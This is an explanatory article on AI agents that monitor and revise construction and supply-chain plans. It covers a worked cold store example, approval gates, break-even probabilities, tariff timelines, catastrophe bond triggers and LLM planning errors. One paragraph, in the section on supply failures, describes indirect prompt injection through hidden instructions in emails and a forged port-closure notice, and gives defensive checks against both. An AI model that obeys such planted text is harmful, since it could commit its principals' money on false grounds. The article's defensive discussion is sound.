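# AI agents that revise long-running plans and act on the changes: failures and oversight

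## What a re-planning agent does, and the example used here

A re-planning agent is an AI system that monitors a plan under way, revises it when conditions change, and may carry out the revision. The plan might be a construction schedule, a factory's production run or the flow of goods from suppliers to shops. People have long revised such plans at weekly or monthly meetings, usually with software to compute the dates and stock levels. Since about 2023, researchers and software companies have been connecting this software to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The combined system can read a storm warning or a supplier's email, work out the effect on the plan and draft a new plan. Some systems can also send the orders and payments the new plan requires.

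A commitment is an order, contract, notice or payment that takes money or effort to reverse. Most of the danger in re-planning agents comes from commitments, because a bad plan does little harm until a person or a program acts on it.

### An invented project

In this fictional example, with invented figures, a contractor is building a cold store (a refrigerated warehouse). Steel for the frame is coming by ship from supplier A. Supplier B can deliver it by road on time, but at a higher price. The contractor has booked a crane to lift the steel and must pay the client for each day the building is late. Then forecasters say a storm may close the port.

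| Fact about the cold store | Figure |
|---|---|
| Steel from supplier A, by ship | €900,000 |
| Fee for cancelling supplier A's order | €180,000 |
| Steel from supplier B, by road, on time | €1,080,000, with a 10% deposit |
| Crane | €6,000 a day |
| Moving the crane booking | €10,000, with five days' notice |
| Float | 4 days |
| Payment for each day the project is late | €15,000 |
| Chance that the storm closes the port | 40% |
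| Delay to the steel if the port closes | 10 days |

Float is the number of days a task can slip before the whole project finishes late. Tasks can have float because the rest of the project isn't always waiting for them. The frame can't go up until both the steel and the crane are on site, for example, but the other tasks may not all need the frame on the first day. The critical path is the chain of tasks with no float. Here the steel has four days of float, so it can arrive four days late without moving the finish date, but a ten-day delay would make the project miss its deadline.

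### The loop

The agent works in a cycle of four steps. It monitors by comparing the plan with incoming data, such as the ship's position, the weather forecast and the supplier's messages. When something departs from the plan, it assesses the effect on dates and costs. If the effect is large enough, it revises the plan. Then the agent or a person executes the revision, and monitoring resumes against the new plan. The trigger is the condition that makes the agent reconsider the plan. For the cold store, it might be any forecast that the steel will arrive more than four days late.

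In plan repair, the agent changes only the part of the plan that the disruption affects instead of starting again. If a ship is late, for example, the agent might reschedule the crane and the frame but leave the drainage work alone. Many planners also set a frozen period, the near part of the plan that the agent may not change on its own, because crews and lorries for the next few days are already on their way.

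Companies have run a slow version of this loop for decades. *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026), by two academics in Supply Chain Management Review, contrasts it with a faster one at a consumer-goods manufacturer. Five days into a month, a monitoring agent found that orders in the company's East region were more than 5% above plan and on course to be 30% above it from day 18. It also found signs that a competitor had run out of stock and that an unplanned promotion was under way. None of these signals would normally have set off a review, but together they put the chance of missing the company's service target above 80%. A second agent then raised the forecast for that region and left the others largely alone, which is plan repair. A third simulated the stock and projected that the eastern warehouse would run out within 14 days. A fourth compared remedies, rejected a rush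 production order as slow and costly, and recommended moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse that had too many. Planners received the recommendation with its costs and remained responsible for approving it and carrying it out. The case illustrates the loop but is weak evidence of its benefits, because the company is unnamed and the outcome can't be checked.

The appeal of these agents is their speed. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, claim that a cycle that once took days can now take minutes. Metzger is an executive at SAP, which sells this kind of software.

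### What a language model adds

The older software at the centre of most planning systems is an optimiser, or solver. A specialist describes the business as a mathematical model, with quantities to choose (how much to ship, on which day), constraints that any plan must satisfy, and a cost to minimise. The solver searches for the cheapest plan that meets every constraint. It does this very well, but it works only with what someone has written into the model, and changing the model takes a specialist.

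Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, kept the solver and added a language model as its interface. Their system, OptiGuide, took questions in plain English about Microsoft's placement of servers in data centres. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system works. A planner types a question, and the software sends it to the language model with examples of earlier questions and the code that answered them. The language model then writes a small change to the mathematical model, often a single extra constraint. The solver runs again with that change, and the language model explains the result in ordinary sentences.

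One of their examples resembles the cold store example. A winter storm shuts a factory for seven days. A planner would once have had to wait for the IT and data science teams to adjust the planning model. With the language model, the planner asks for a plan that avoids the factory and receives one, along with its cost, the demand it would leave unmet and its effect on profit.

The language model can also use written text, which a solver cannot, and much of what disrupts a plan arrives in that form, such as a port notice or a new safety rule. Simchi-Levi and colleagues mention a car maker that ran thousands of supplier contracts through a language model and found millions of dollars in volume discounts its buyers had never claimed.

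By the team's own account, planners at Microsoft now get answers in minutes instead of days, and spend about 23% less time investigating how the system fills orders. The answers were around 90% accurate with GPT-4, a model several generations old, so a current one would probably do better. The kind of error matters more than the rate, though. Suppose the language model misreads a notice of shorter working hours at the port as a full closure. The solver will then return the optimal plan for a closed port, and nobody could detect the mistake from the arithmetic. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also say that language models could not yet reliably write the whole mathematical model of a complex industrial operation, and that no adequate tools existed for checking such a model.

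### Three degrees of authority

How much such an error costs depends on what the agent may do with its plan.

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only proposes changes. It might report that the storm threatens the steel and that supplier B could deliver on time, and a person then writes to both suppliers. JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, uses an agent this way to correct sales plans. The agent compares daily sales with the plan, looks for the cause of any gap and recommends an update to the business staff (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning*).

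Alternatively, the agent acts only after approval. It prepares the cancellation for A, the order for B and the deposit, then all three stop at an approval gate, a point where an action is held until a person accepts or rejects it. Once the person accepts them, the software carries them out.

Alternatively, the agent acts first and people audit later. The agent sends the order to B overnight, perhaps within a spending limit, and the project manager finds it in a log the next morning. Walmart (2025) describes something similar for its own stock. Its "self-healing inventory" system detects when goods are piling up in one place and running short in another, and automatically redirects them before shops notice.

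The same agent can have different degrees of authority for different actions, and generally should. For example, it doesn't need approval to correct an arrival date. According to *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026), analysts at Gartner, a technology research firm, recommend that companies assess how valuable, complex and risky a planning decision is before choosing whether AI should support, augment or automate it. The analysts think routine restocking is a good candidate for automation and the design of a supply network a poor one.

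Product labels don't reliably show which arrangement a buyer is getting. Engineers often use "human on the loop" for a system that acts while a person watches, but the academics writing in Supply Chain Management Review use it for one where planners approve every action. A better test is what happens when no staff are working overnight. If the agent only proposes changes, nothing happens; if it needs approval, the order waits in a queue; and if it acts first, supplier B has an order by morning.

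### Why the step from recommending to executing matters

Zhang (2026) writes in *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent that places a purchase instead of suggesting one "converts intent into economic commitment". Zhang imagines a manufacturer whose software switches to a backup supplier during a shortage, within its permitted tolerances. The parts arrive on time, but weeks later defects rise. The buyers then discover that the backup supplier's warranty is different and that nobody can tell whether the software had authority to accept it. In a second imagined case, the software buys during a price spike, and the invoices differ from the expected cost by 12%. The supplier insists the order was valid. Both cases are hypothetical and come from an opinion piece, but the mechanism they describe needs little proof.

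In the cold store example, if the agent recommends leaving supplier A and the storm then turns out to sea, the contractor has lost a few minutes of reading, but if the agent has already cancelled, the contractor owes €180,000. Other people will also have acted on the agent's messages. Supplier B may have started cutting steel, and the crane company may have promised the old dates to another site. A recommendation also leaves time before the order for someone to notice that the port had only cut its hours. Zhang points out that automated execution can reduce that time from days to seconds.

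Waiting for approval, however, costs money when options are expiring. The crane company wants five days' notice even if the project manager is on holiday, and a contractor who insists on approving every change may approve one too late for it to be worth making. The case for an approval gate is therefore strongest when an action is expensive to reverse and can safely wait a few hours, and much weaker for cheap, urgent changes.

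### What is in use in 2026

Companies are using agents for parts of this loop. The documented uses are narrower than the advertised ones, and nearly all the figures come from the companies that built or bought the systems.

SAP's *AI Agents to Take Over 100,000 Manual Order Confirmations at Lemvigh‑Müller* (2026) is one of the more detailed accounts. Lemvigh-Müller, a Danish wholesaler of steel, plumbing and electrical goods, sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year to more than 2,000 suppliers. Around 60% of the confirmations come back as documents that ordinary software cannot easily process. One agent now sorts the emails, a second extracts prices, quantities and dates, and a third compares them with the original order. The software processes matching confirmations automatically and flags deviations for further handling. The 100,000 in the title appears to be the full workload, since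 the wholesaler has started with selected inboxes, and SAP says it is too early to measure the effect on error rates. The agents mostly perform the monitoring step. They can detect that a steel delivery will be late, but the account does not describe them helping to choose another supplier.

Agents are further along in payments. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, says in *Drive smarter spend strategies with AI* that its agent "autonomously ran" 14 batches in five weeks, with a total of 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million (about $8,400 each). CFOtech US reports that the figures come from a single customer. The agent prepares the payments autonomously, but a person or a separate system has to approve the release of the money, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*.

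JD.com's results are larger in scope and harder to judge. Qi and colleagues, several of whom work there, report that weekly data processing and analysis took about 40% less time, that the share of plans that came within 5% of the outcome rose by 22%, and that product availability improved by 2–3%. They compare the results with earlier performance and describe no control group, so other changes in the business could explain some of the improvement.

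Walmart's system has the most authority of the group. *Walmart Extends US Supply Chain Changes to Global Operations* reports that Walmart told PYMNTS the system had saved more than $55 million. But Walmart lists it separately from its "agentic AI tools", so it may well run on conventional automation without a language model. It also moves goods that Walmart already owns, so a mistake such as sending a lorry to the wrong shop is a much smaller problem than signing a contract with the wrong supplier.

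Vendors' descriptions go further than any of this. Oracle (2026) announced applications that can "make and execute decisions" in finance and supply chains. For construction, it describes a risk agent that monitors the weather, the news and supplies while a scheduling agent drafts alternative timetables. This closely resembles the cold store example, but Oracle names no contractor using it. Microsoft's *From intelligence to impact* advertises a procurement agent that traces a delayed component to the affected orders and suggests a response for a procurement lead to review. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) includes a claim that Walmart uses a negotiating agent across thousands of suppliers, but the source is the website of the company selling the agent. In *A look into the future* (2025), Roland Berger imagines agents running entire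 construction projects but admits that most large projects use isolated AI tools, if any.

Adoption figures vary with the survey question. Using an agent somewhere in a company seems fairly common, but letting it run unsupervised is still rare. The World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous orchestration is the next frontier in supply chain management* cites research in which about 40% of companies used agentic AI. When Gartner (2025) asked 360 IT application leaders about agents that need no human oversight, only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying them. A later Gartner survey of 140 supply chain leaders, covered in IT-Online's *AI is not driving supply chain operating model transformation* (2026), found that 17% were redesigning their processes around AI immediately and 83% were adding it gradually.

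The most quoted number in the field comes from Gartner (2026), which predicted in March that AI would resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. The press release gives no method for the estimate and doesn't define a disruption or what counts as resolving one. If a pallet arriving a day late counts, 60% might be easy to reach and would be little guide to how well AI handles storms or problems at ports. Gartner (2025) made a different prediction, about products on sale, expecting half of cross-functional supply chain software to use agents that execute decisions by 2030. Gibson reports that in October 2026 the firm predicted that only 5% of organisations automating their planning would make even 10% of their planning decisions autonomously by 2030. That could fit with the 60% forecast if most disruptions are small and never reach a planner, but anyone quoting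 the 60% forecast ought to quote the 5% one too.

Gartner advises companies in the March release to fully automate only low-risk decisions for now, and to use AI to assist human judgment on the rest. Replacing a €900,000 steel order because of a 40% chance of a storm is not a low-risk decision, so under this advice a person would make it with help from AI.

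## Deciding when an event justifies changing the plan

A storm warning should prompt an agent to review its plan, but whether to change the plan depends on how likely the storm is and what each response would cost. The same applies to bad news from a supplier or a new tariff, although these reach the agent in different forms and mislead it in different ways.

### The break-even probability

For the cold store the arithmetic is short. Assume that the crane company's next free slot is ten days after the current booking.

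If the contractor keeps the plan and the port stays open, the storm costs nothing. If the port closes, the steel arrives ten days late and the crane stands idle for those ten days at €6,000 a day, costing €60,000. The schedule has four days of float, so the building is six days late, which costs another €90,000 at €15,000 a day. The total is €150,000, so with a 40% chance of closure, keeping the plan costs €60,000 on average.

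If the contractor moves the crane, it pays the €10,000 fee and avoids the idle days. But the frame then goes up ten days later even if the steel arrives on time, so the contractor also pays for six late days. This option costs €100,000 whatever the weather.

Switching to supplier B means paying supplier A's €180,000 cancellation fee and €180,000 more for the steel.

| Option | Cost if the port stays open | Cost if the port closes | Average at a 40% chance |
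|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | €0 | €150,000 | €60,000 |
| Move the crane | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Switch to supplier B | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |

Switching would lose money even if a storm were certain, because the storm would cost only €150,000. But switching is the only option that delivers the building on time in a storm, so an agent instructed only to protect the finish date would choose it.

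Moving the crane costs €100,000 and would prevent a €150,000 loss if the closure happens, so it pays only when the chance of closure exceeds two thirds. Meteorologists call this threshold the cost–loss ratio, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. At a 40% chance of closure, the contractor should leave the crane where it is.

Comparing the costs of the two possible errors gives the same answer. A false alarm means changing the plan for an event that never happens, which here costs €100,000 more than doing nothing. A missed alarm means keeping the old plan when the event does happen, which here costs €50,000 more than moving the crane. Since a false alarm costs twice as much, the contractor should act only if the odds of closure are at least two to one.

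Higher stakes don't always justify earlier action. If the client charged €30,000 for each late day instead of €15,000, the break-even point would rise to 79%, because moving the crane is certain to make the building late. A threshold such as "act above 50%" therefore has to be recalculated for each project.

An agent benefits from a lower threshold for reconsidering the plan than for changing it, because recalculating takes almost no effort. But if the agent reconsiders only when a delay is longer than the float, it will miss a three-day delay that would still leave the crane idle at a cost of €18,000.

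### What the next forecast is worth

The crane company wants five days' notice, so the contractor can wait until that deadline before deciding. Suppose a new forecast will arrive before then, and that it's equally likely to put the chance of closure at 75% or at 5%. The two must average 40%, today's forecast, or today's forecast would already be different. At 75%, keeping the plan would cost €112,500 on average, so the contractor would move the crane and pay €100,000. At 5%, it would keep the plan, which would cost €7,500 on average. The average cost over both cases is €53,750, which is €6,250 less than committing to the current plan today.

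That €6,250 is the value of waiting. If the notice deadline were today and the crane company offered to extend it by a day for €8,000, the contractor should refuse. A perfect forecast would cut the average cost by €20,000, to €40,000, so no forecast can be worth more than €20,000 here. A forecast that could only move the chance to 30% or 50% would be worth nothing, however accurate, because the contractor would keep the plan either way.

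An agent should report when each option expires and which forecasts will arrive before then. Often the best recommendation is to wait until a set time, such as Thursday morning, and then recalculate. Acting on every forecast as it arrives can make an agent switch back and forth, paying a fee each time.

### Storms

Forecasts are the easiest of these inputs to use because they come with probabilities and days of warning, from public bodies with no stake in the steel. But the contractor needs to know whether the port will close, and a forecaster may give the chance that the storm's centre will pass within a certain distance. If that chance is 40%, and the port closes in half of such storms, the chance of closure is only 20% and keeping the plan costs €30,000 on average. To catch cases where one probability is mistaken for the other, the agent should record the exact event beside each probability,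 and someone should compare past forecasts with the port's actual closures.

Storm data also goes stale within hours. As Hurricane Beryl passed Jamaica in July 2024, successive official updates put its central pressure at 959, 961 and then 965 millibars, according to Artemis, a news site that covers catastrophe insurance. Rising pressure generally means a weakening storm, so an agent still using the 959 reading would have overestimated Beryl's strength. An agent can check whether a newer reading exists by comparing the time on the one it has with the forecaster's publication schedule.

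Software can also misjudge an event by ignoring units. Suppose a port stops unloading when the wind passes 40 knots, and the forecast is 60 kilometres an hour, or about 32 knots. The port stays open, but software that drops the unit compares 60 with 40 and reports a closure. To prevent this, the software can reject any number without a unit and convert the rest to the same unit before comparing them.

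### Supply failures

The agent has to use emails, order confirmations and tracking data to estimate how likely a supplier is to fail, and bad news often comes late. Supplier A might learn on Monday that a machine has broken down but not tell the contractor until Friday, after trying to fix it quietly. An agent that takes four days of silence to mean the order is on schedule will miss the problem. It should ask for confirmation on set dates and investigate when no answer comes.

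Reports may also be partial. "Shipped" can mean that seven of ten loads are on board. The agent would catch this by comparing quantities as well as dates with the original order, as the agents at Lemvigh-Müller do with order confirmations. Delivery times can be ambiguous too. If a supplier promises the steel in "ten working days", that is usually 14 calendar days. If the agent moved the crane by only ten calendar days, the crane would stand idle for four, at a cost of €24,000. The agent can expose the error by sending the supplier a calendar date to confirm.

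Suppliers' own interests can also affect what they report. Supplier A would lose a €900,000 order if the contractor left, so it has a reason to promise a date it may not meet. Supplier B gains if the storm sounds worse than it is. The best check is evidence that neither supplier controls, such as the ship's position. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Turns Supply Planning Into a Continuous, Autonomous System* describes agents that use vessel data, port congestion, the weather and each carrier's history to estimate the risk to each shipment. It credits DHL Express's delay alerts with reducing customer inquiries by 40%. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, since customers might ask fewer questions because DHL had written to them first.

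Some false reports are deliberate. A language model receives both its instructions and outside documents as text, so a stranger can hide instructions in an email or web page and the model may follow them. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection. A fraudster could also trigger a change of plan without hidden instructions, by sending an email with the port authority's logo that announces a two-week closure. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would find none. Checking the closure through a separate route, such as the port's own website or a phone number the contractor already had on file, can expose the fraud. Two news sites that copied the same email count as one source.

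### Rule changes

A new rule is a written text, usually with an effective date and a list of exemptions, and a court may later strike it down. All of this happened with US tariffs in 2025 and 2026.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) recounts how quickly President Trump changed the 2025 tariffs he imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Less than a week after setting one tariff on Chinese goods at 34%, he raised it to 84%, and the next day to 125%. A company that reviewed its plans weekly could have missed the 84% rate. *Presidential 2025 Tariff Actions* (Hammond and Burkhart, 2026), a timeline compiled for Congress, records that the same tariff fell to 10% in mid-May. If an importer had cancelled a Chinese order in April because of the 125% rate, most of the reason for cancelling would have been gone about five weeks later.

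Their timeline contains many entries that would mislead an agent acting on the announcement alone.

| Announcement in 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1 February: 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico, from 4 February | On 3 February the president paused both tariffs until 4 March |
| 2 April: higher rates for listed countries, from 9 April | The rates took effect on 9 April, and the same day the president suspended them for 90 days, except for China |
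| 12 July: 30% on Mexican goods from 1 August, in a letter on social media | On 31 July, again on social media, the president delayed the increase by 90 days |
| 31 July: new rates by country, from 7 August | For goods already in transit, the date was 5 October |
| 29 September: a 15% rate for cars from the EU | The rate applied retroactively from 1 August |

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The president responded the same day with a temporary 10% duty under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 permits duties of up to 15% (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs; Temporary Section 122 Surcharge Now Applies*, 2026), so an agent that took the maximum rate from the statute would have overestimated the duty by 50%.

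On 7 May the US Court of International Trade ruled that the temporary duty was unlawful too. An agent that read the headline might have removed the 10% from its costs, which would have been a mistake for nearly every importer. The National Law Review's *US Tariff Update* (2026) explains that the court granted relief only to two companies and the state of Washington, and that everyone else still had to pay. An appeals court later suspended that relief while it considered the case, according to The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026).

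The duty expired on 24 July, but Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire* reports that on 23 July the government announced new duties of 10% and 12.5% on most imports, to start when the old one ended. An agent that expected the expiry to make imports cheaper would therefore have been wrong again.

An agent revising a plan at the end of 2026 could easily mistake a proposed rule for one already in force. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 35% on goods from 14 economies. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) stresses that these are not in effect, that the public can comment until 5 January 2027 and that hearings begin on 25 January. Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) adds that the government has announced no effective date. An agent searching the text for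 one would find 5 January, the comment deadline. A separate customs rule on foreign importers does take effect that day, which adds to the confusion. The date is also written 01/05/2027 in American notation, which a European system may store as 1 May. Wiley Rein's note uses "today" for the day of the announcement, but the copy on the Legal 500 website is dated 1 December, so an agent could also get the announcement date wrong.

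The proposed rates are also hard to interpret, and most are maximums. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) lists 35% for Vietnam, or 20% if it reaches a trade agreement, and 20% or 10% for Singapore. For many goods, existing duties would count towards the new rate instead of adding to it. Steel already subject to separate national security duties would be exempt unless it came from China, according to Torres Trade Law's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). An agent that overlooked this exemption and added Japan's 15% rate to a €900,000 steel order would overstate the order's cost by €135,000.

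Official databases can lag behind the law. In November 2026 the US government extended an exemption for certain Chinese products that was about to expire. Customs officials hadn't finished programming the new date when the old one passed, so their systems showed a gap in the exemption. Newsroom America's *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027* (2026) says importers should not owe the duties for that period. An agent connected to the customs system would have had wrong information about the exemption from the most authoritative source available.

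Requiring the agent to fill in a short record before a rule can affect a plan would catch most of these errors. The record includes who issued the rule, whether it is proposed, in force, suspended or expired, when it applies, which goods and countries it covers, and whether it applies to this importer. Each entry quotes the official text. If that text conflicts with the customs system, or the agent can't fill in an entry, a person reviews the record.

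A proposed tariff can still justify preparation. The agent can treat it like a storm, as an event with a probability and a date, and calculate the break-even point. The probability estimate will be much rougher, because forecasters have records of thousands of storms and nobody has a comparable record of tariff proposals.

The possibility that a court will reverse a duty also affects whether to change the plan, because the importer may get the money back. Customs began processing refunds of about $166 billion in IEEPA duties in spring 2026, but the outcome is unsettled. *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that lawyers for the importers have asked the trade court to return the money automatically to everyone eligible. The government says universal refunds are unlawful, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't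 Tells Fed. Circ*. A separate lawsuit filed on 2 December concerns more than $31 billion collected under the temporary 10% duty.

Refunds also depend on deadlines. Customs normally finalises a duty 314 days after the goods enter, and the importer then has 180 days to protest. For goods that entered on 1 March 2026, the duty becomes final around 9 January 2027 and the protest period ends in early July. An agent that handles tariffs should track both dates.

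A company that cancelled a supplier to avoid a tariff cannot similarly reclaim its cancellation fee. This is a reason to pay a doubtful duty and wait, though not every company can afford to. James (2026), in *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*, reports that a food importer in the new lawsuit paid about $465,000 and said the duties had put pressure on its cash flow.

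### Money released automatically on weather data

Governments and insurers have used automatic weather triggers for years, with far more money at stake than in the cold store. Parametric insurance pays when a measurement, such as air pressure or rainfall, crosses an agreed level, so nobody has to inspect the damage first. Investors in a catastrophe bond put in money at the start and receive a return, but lose some or all of that money if a disaster meets a similar trigger.

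Jamaica has bought this protection through the World Bank since 2021. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes the latest bond's trigger. A grid of 19 boxes covers the island and the sea around it, and each box has its own pressure threshold. If a storm's central pressure is below a box's threshold when the storm crosses that box, Jamaica receives 30% to 100% of the money, with a larger share for stronger storms. The 2024 bond, worth $150 million, also used 19 boxes.

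Hurricane Beryl passed south of Jamaica in July, within months of the 2024 bond's issue, and the bond paid nothing. Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, calculates that it would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. Critics blamed the trigger. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) noted that the whole island was officially a disaster area. The Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) objected to the very specific pressure condition, and to investors' returns of around 15% a year when such bonds don't pay.

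The dispute is about basis risk, the gap between what a trigger measures and the actual loss. It can leave victims without money or cause a payout when there is little damage. Meenan argues that Beryl was not an example of basis risk. The bond was meant for storms so severe that they come about once in 42 years, while Beryl was only the fifth most damaging in 25 years. The government said it didn't expect every storm to trigger every instrument. Costs were between $85 million and $200 million, and the government had enough money from other sources to cover them, including $26.9 million from a regional insurance scheme and access to $207 million in credit.

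The damage comparison is the most convincing of these points, though Meenan acknowledges that 25 years is a short record. The government's statement is weaker evidence because the government had chosen and paid for the bond. The trigger seems to have worked as designed, but that doesn't settle whether Jamaica should have bought that design at that price, or answer the critics' complaint about cost.

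Hurricane Melissa made landfall in October 2025, and this time the bond paid in full. A separate firm, AIR Worldwide, made the calculation from the pressure and path reported by the US National Hurricane Center (World Bank, 2025). The firm confirmed the result nine days after landfall, and Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout* reported that the money would arrive by 1 December. The regional insurance scheme was faster: it confirmed $70.8 million for the storm itself within days, and $21.1 million for heavy rain soon followed, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025).

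Jamaica's new bond provides $200 million and should pay out more often than the previous one, which Hurricane Beryl did not trigger. The modelled chance of a payout is 3.86% a year, or about once in 26 years, compared with 2.34% for the previous bond. Part of the difference may come from a change of modelling firm. Investors receive a margin of 6.75% a year for an expected annual loss of 2.48%, so the protection is expensive. Anyone who sets a trigger faces a similar choice, because a more sensitive trigger misses fewer disasters but costs more to maintain.

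Two storms are too few to say how often such triggers fail, but the procedure is worth copying. Before any storm formed, the parties agreed on the formula, the data source and the firm doing the calculation, and none of the three depended on Jamaica's or the investors' judgment afterwards. They also allowed time for checking, since storm data can change after the event. Artemis' *Jamaica cat bond price down slightly* suggests that the possibility of a revision slightly lowered the bond's price after Beryl, even though nobody in the market expected one.

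Any trigger with a sharp threshold will produce near misses. In June 2025, Hurricane Erick's estimated pressure was only a couple of millibars above the level that would trigger a payout from a Mexican catastrophe bond (Artemis, *Major hurricane Erick puts Mexico parametric Pacific coast IBRD cat bond on-watch*, 2025). With a reading that close, a small error in the data can change whether the bond pays.

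Jamaica's bond pays out based on what a storm has done, whereas a re-planning agent usually has to act on a forecast. Forecast-based humanitarian aid is a closer parallel. The Red Cross and some United Nations agencies release money when a forecast crosses an agreed threshold, so that people can move animals or strengthen their houses before the flood or storm arrives. But a forecast trigger combines basis risk with the risk that the forecast is wrong, so the agencies have to accept that they will sometimes pay for a disaster that doesn't come.

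The cold store has basis risk as well. An agent that moves the crane whenever the forecast wind at the port passes a set speed would miss a closure caused by high waves on a day with little wind. It might also move the crane for a six-hour closure that delays the steel by less than a day. A trigger based on the steel's expected arrival would match the actual loss more closely, but the carrier or supplier A provides that date and may be slow to admit a delay. The wind forecast is available sooner, and nobody involved can distort it. The contractor can use both. When the forecast wind is high, the agent recalculates and asks the crane company about later slots, which costs nothing. It moves the booking only if the chance of closure is above two thirds and the port or the ship's position confirms that the steel is likely to be late.

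## Working out the revised plan

When an event might justify a change, the agent has to work out what the new plan would be. It can recompute the whole plan, repair the affected part, or ask a language model to write a new one. The method also affects whether the agent should act, because a revision that takes less work is worth making even when it is less likely to be needed.

### Computing the whole plan again

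Large plans change too often to optimise once from start to finish, so planners usually give the solver a moving time window, called a rolling horizon. The solver might plan the next eight weeks, but the company carries out only the first week of that plan. The software then records what happened, moves the window forward a week and solves again.

In each run, the software marks finished tasks as done and locks anything under way or committed, so that the solver can't cancel an order for steel that has already left supplier A. It then loads new information, such as a later arrival date. The solver finds the cheapest plan for the window, and the company releases the near-term part to crews and suppliers and keeps the rest provisional.

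Because the solver considers every task at once, it can find savings far from the disruption. For example, it might send the idle crane to another of the contractor's sites, which nobody looking only at the steel frame would think of.

The solver also ignores everything after the window ends, which can produce bad decisions. Suppose the window covers the next four weeks and the cold store is due in twelve. The crane fee and the idle days fall inside the window, but the payments for finishing late don't. Within the window, moving the crane costs €10,000, while keeping the booking costs €24,000 on average (a 40% chance of €60,000), so the solver moves the crane. Over the whole project, however, moving it costs €100,000, while keeping the booking costs €60,000 on average. The usual remedy is to put a price on the state of the project at the end of the window, which here would be €15,000 for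 each day of delay to the frame beyond its float.

Full re-planning can also change far more than it needs to. Unless the model includes a penalty for changes, the solver will choose a plan that is €200 cheaper even if it means moving forty bookings.

### Repairing the plan

Plan repair starts at the task that the event affects and works outwards. The software finds the tasks that depend on the late steel and delays them, then does the same for the tasks that depend on those. All other tasks keep their dates. If the result breaks a constraint or costs too much, the software allows a few more tasks to move and tries again.

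For the cold store, the narrowest repair moves only the frame and the work that follows it, which leaves the building six days late if the port closes. A slightly wider repair recovers three of those days. While crews wait for the steel, they do work that was planned for after the frame but doesn't need it, such as paving the yard. Bringing the crews in early costs €12,000, but three fewer late days save €45,000. The contractor can still choose this repair after the port has closed, so it spends nothing if the storm misses.

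| | Frame and later work slip | Other work goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Days late | 6 | 3 |
| Cost of keeping the plan if the port closes | €150,000 | €117,000 |
| Cost of moving the crane | €100,000 | €67,000 |
| Break-even chance of closure | 67% | 57% |

At today's 40% chance, the contractor should still leave the crane alone, since that now costs €46,800 on average. At 60% it should move the crane, but an agent still using the old threshold of two thirds would leave it. So the agent has to look for the best available revision before comparing the options, and recalculate the threshold whenever it finds a better one.

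Repairing a plan isn't reliably quicker to compute than making a new one, though people sometimes recommend it for that reason. Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček argue in *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments* that repair doesn't straightforwardly save computing time for a single agent. They suggest that communication overhead may matter much more when several agents cooperate. A building site has a similar overhead, because every date the agent moves means a message to a crew, a supplier or a haulage firm, and some of them will object. A solver could probably recompute a plan as small as the cold store's in seconds, so the better reason to repair it is that fewer people have to change what they are doing.

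Each repair may be sensible given the plan it started from, but after ten repairs the project can be following a sequence that nobody would have chosen. A contractor can guard against this by recomputing the whole plan every week or so and adopting the new plan only if it saves enough to justify the changes.

### Asking a language model for a plan

The quickest method to set up uses a language model instead of a mathematical one. The software puts the current plan, the event and the rules into a prompt, and the language model writes a new schedule. The prompt can include vague preferences that are hard to express as equations, such as a client's dislike of noisy work on Fridays. But this method doesn't guarantee that the dates in the new schedule are consistent.

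Chang and Gerng (2025) tested this in *ALAS* with a planning problem about a 6:00 pm family dinner near Boston. James lands at the airport at 1:00 pm and has to rent a car, Emily lands at 2:30 pm and needs a lift, and Michael arrives home by car at 3:00 pm. Somebody has to collect Grandma, who lives half an hour from home, and Sarah has to stay home to watch the oven. The airport is an hour from both houses. At noon, the family learns that James won't land until 4:00 pm.

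DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each failed to produce a valid new plan in seven of ten runs. In the failed runs, they broke the rules by sending Emily home by taxi, collected Grandma too late, or missed the dinner.

One of the failed plans, from a model that Chang and Gerng don't name, wrongly concludes that Grandma can't come to dinner. Michael could leave home at three, meet Emily at the airport at four, reach Grandma's house at five and have everyone home by half past five. The model instead sent Michael and Emily straight home after allowing half an hour at the airport for luggage, although Emily had landed almost two hours earlier. A solver given the same travel times would have found the detour. On a building site, this kind of mistake might lead a contractor to pay €360,000 to switch to supplier B in the belief that no cheaper plan exists.

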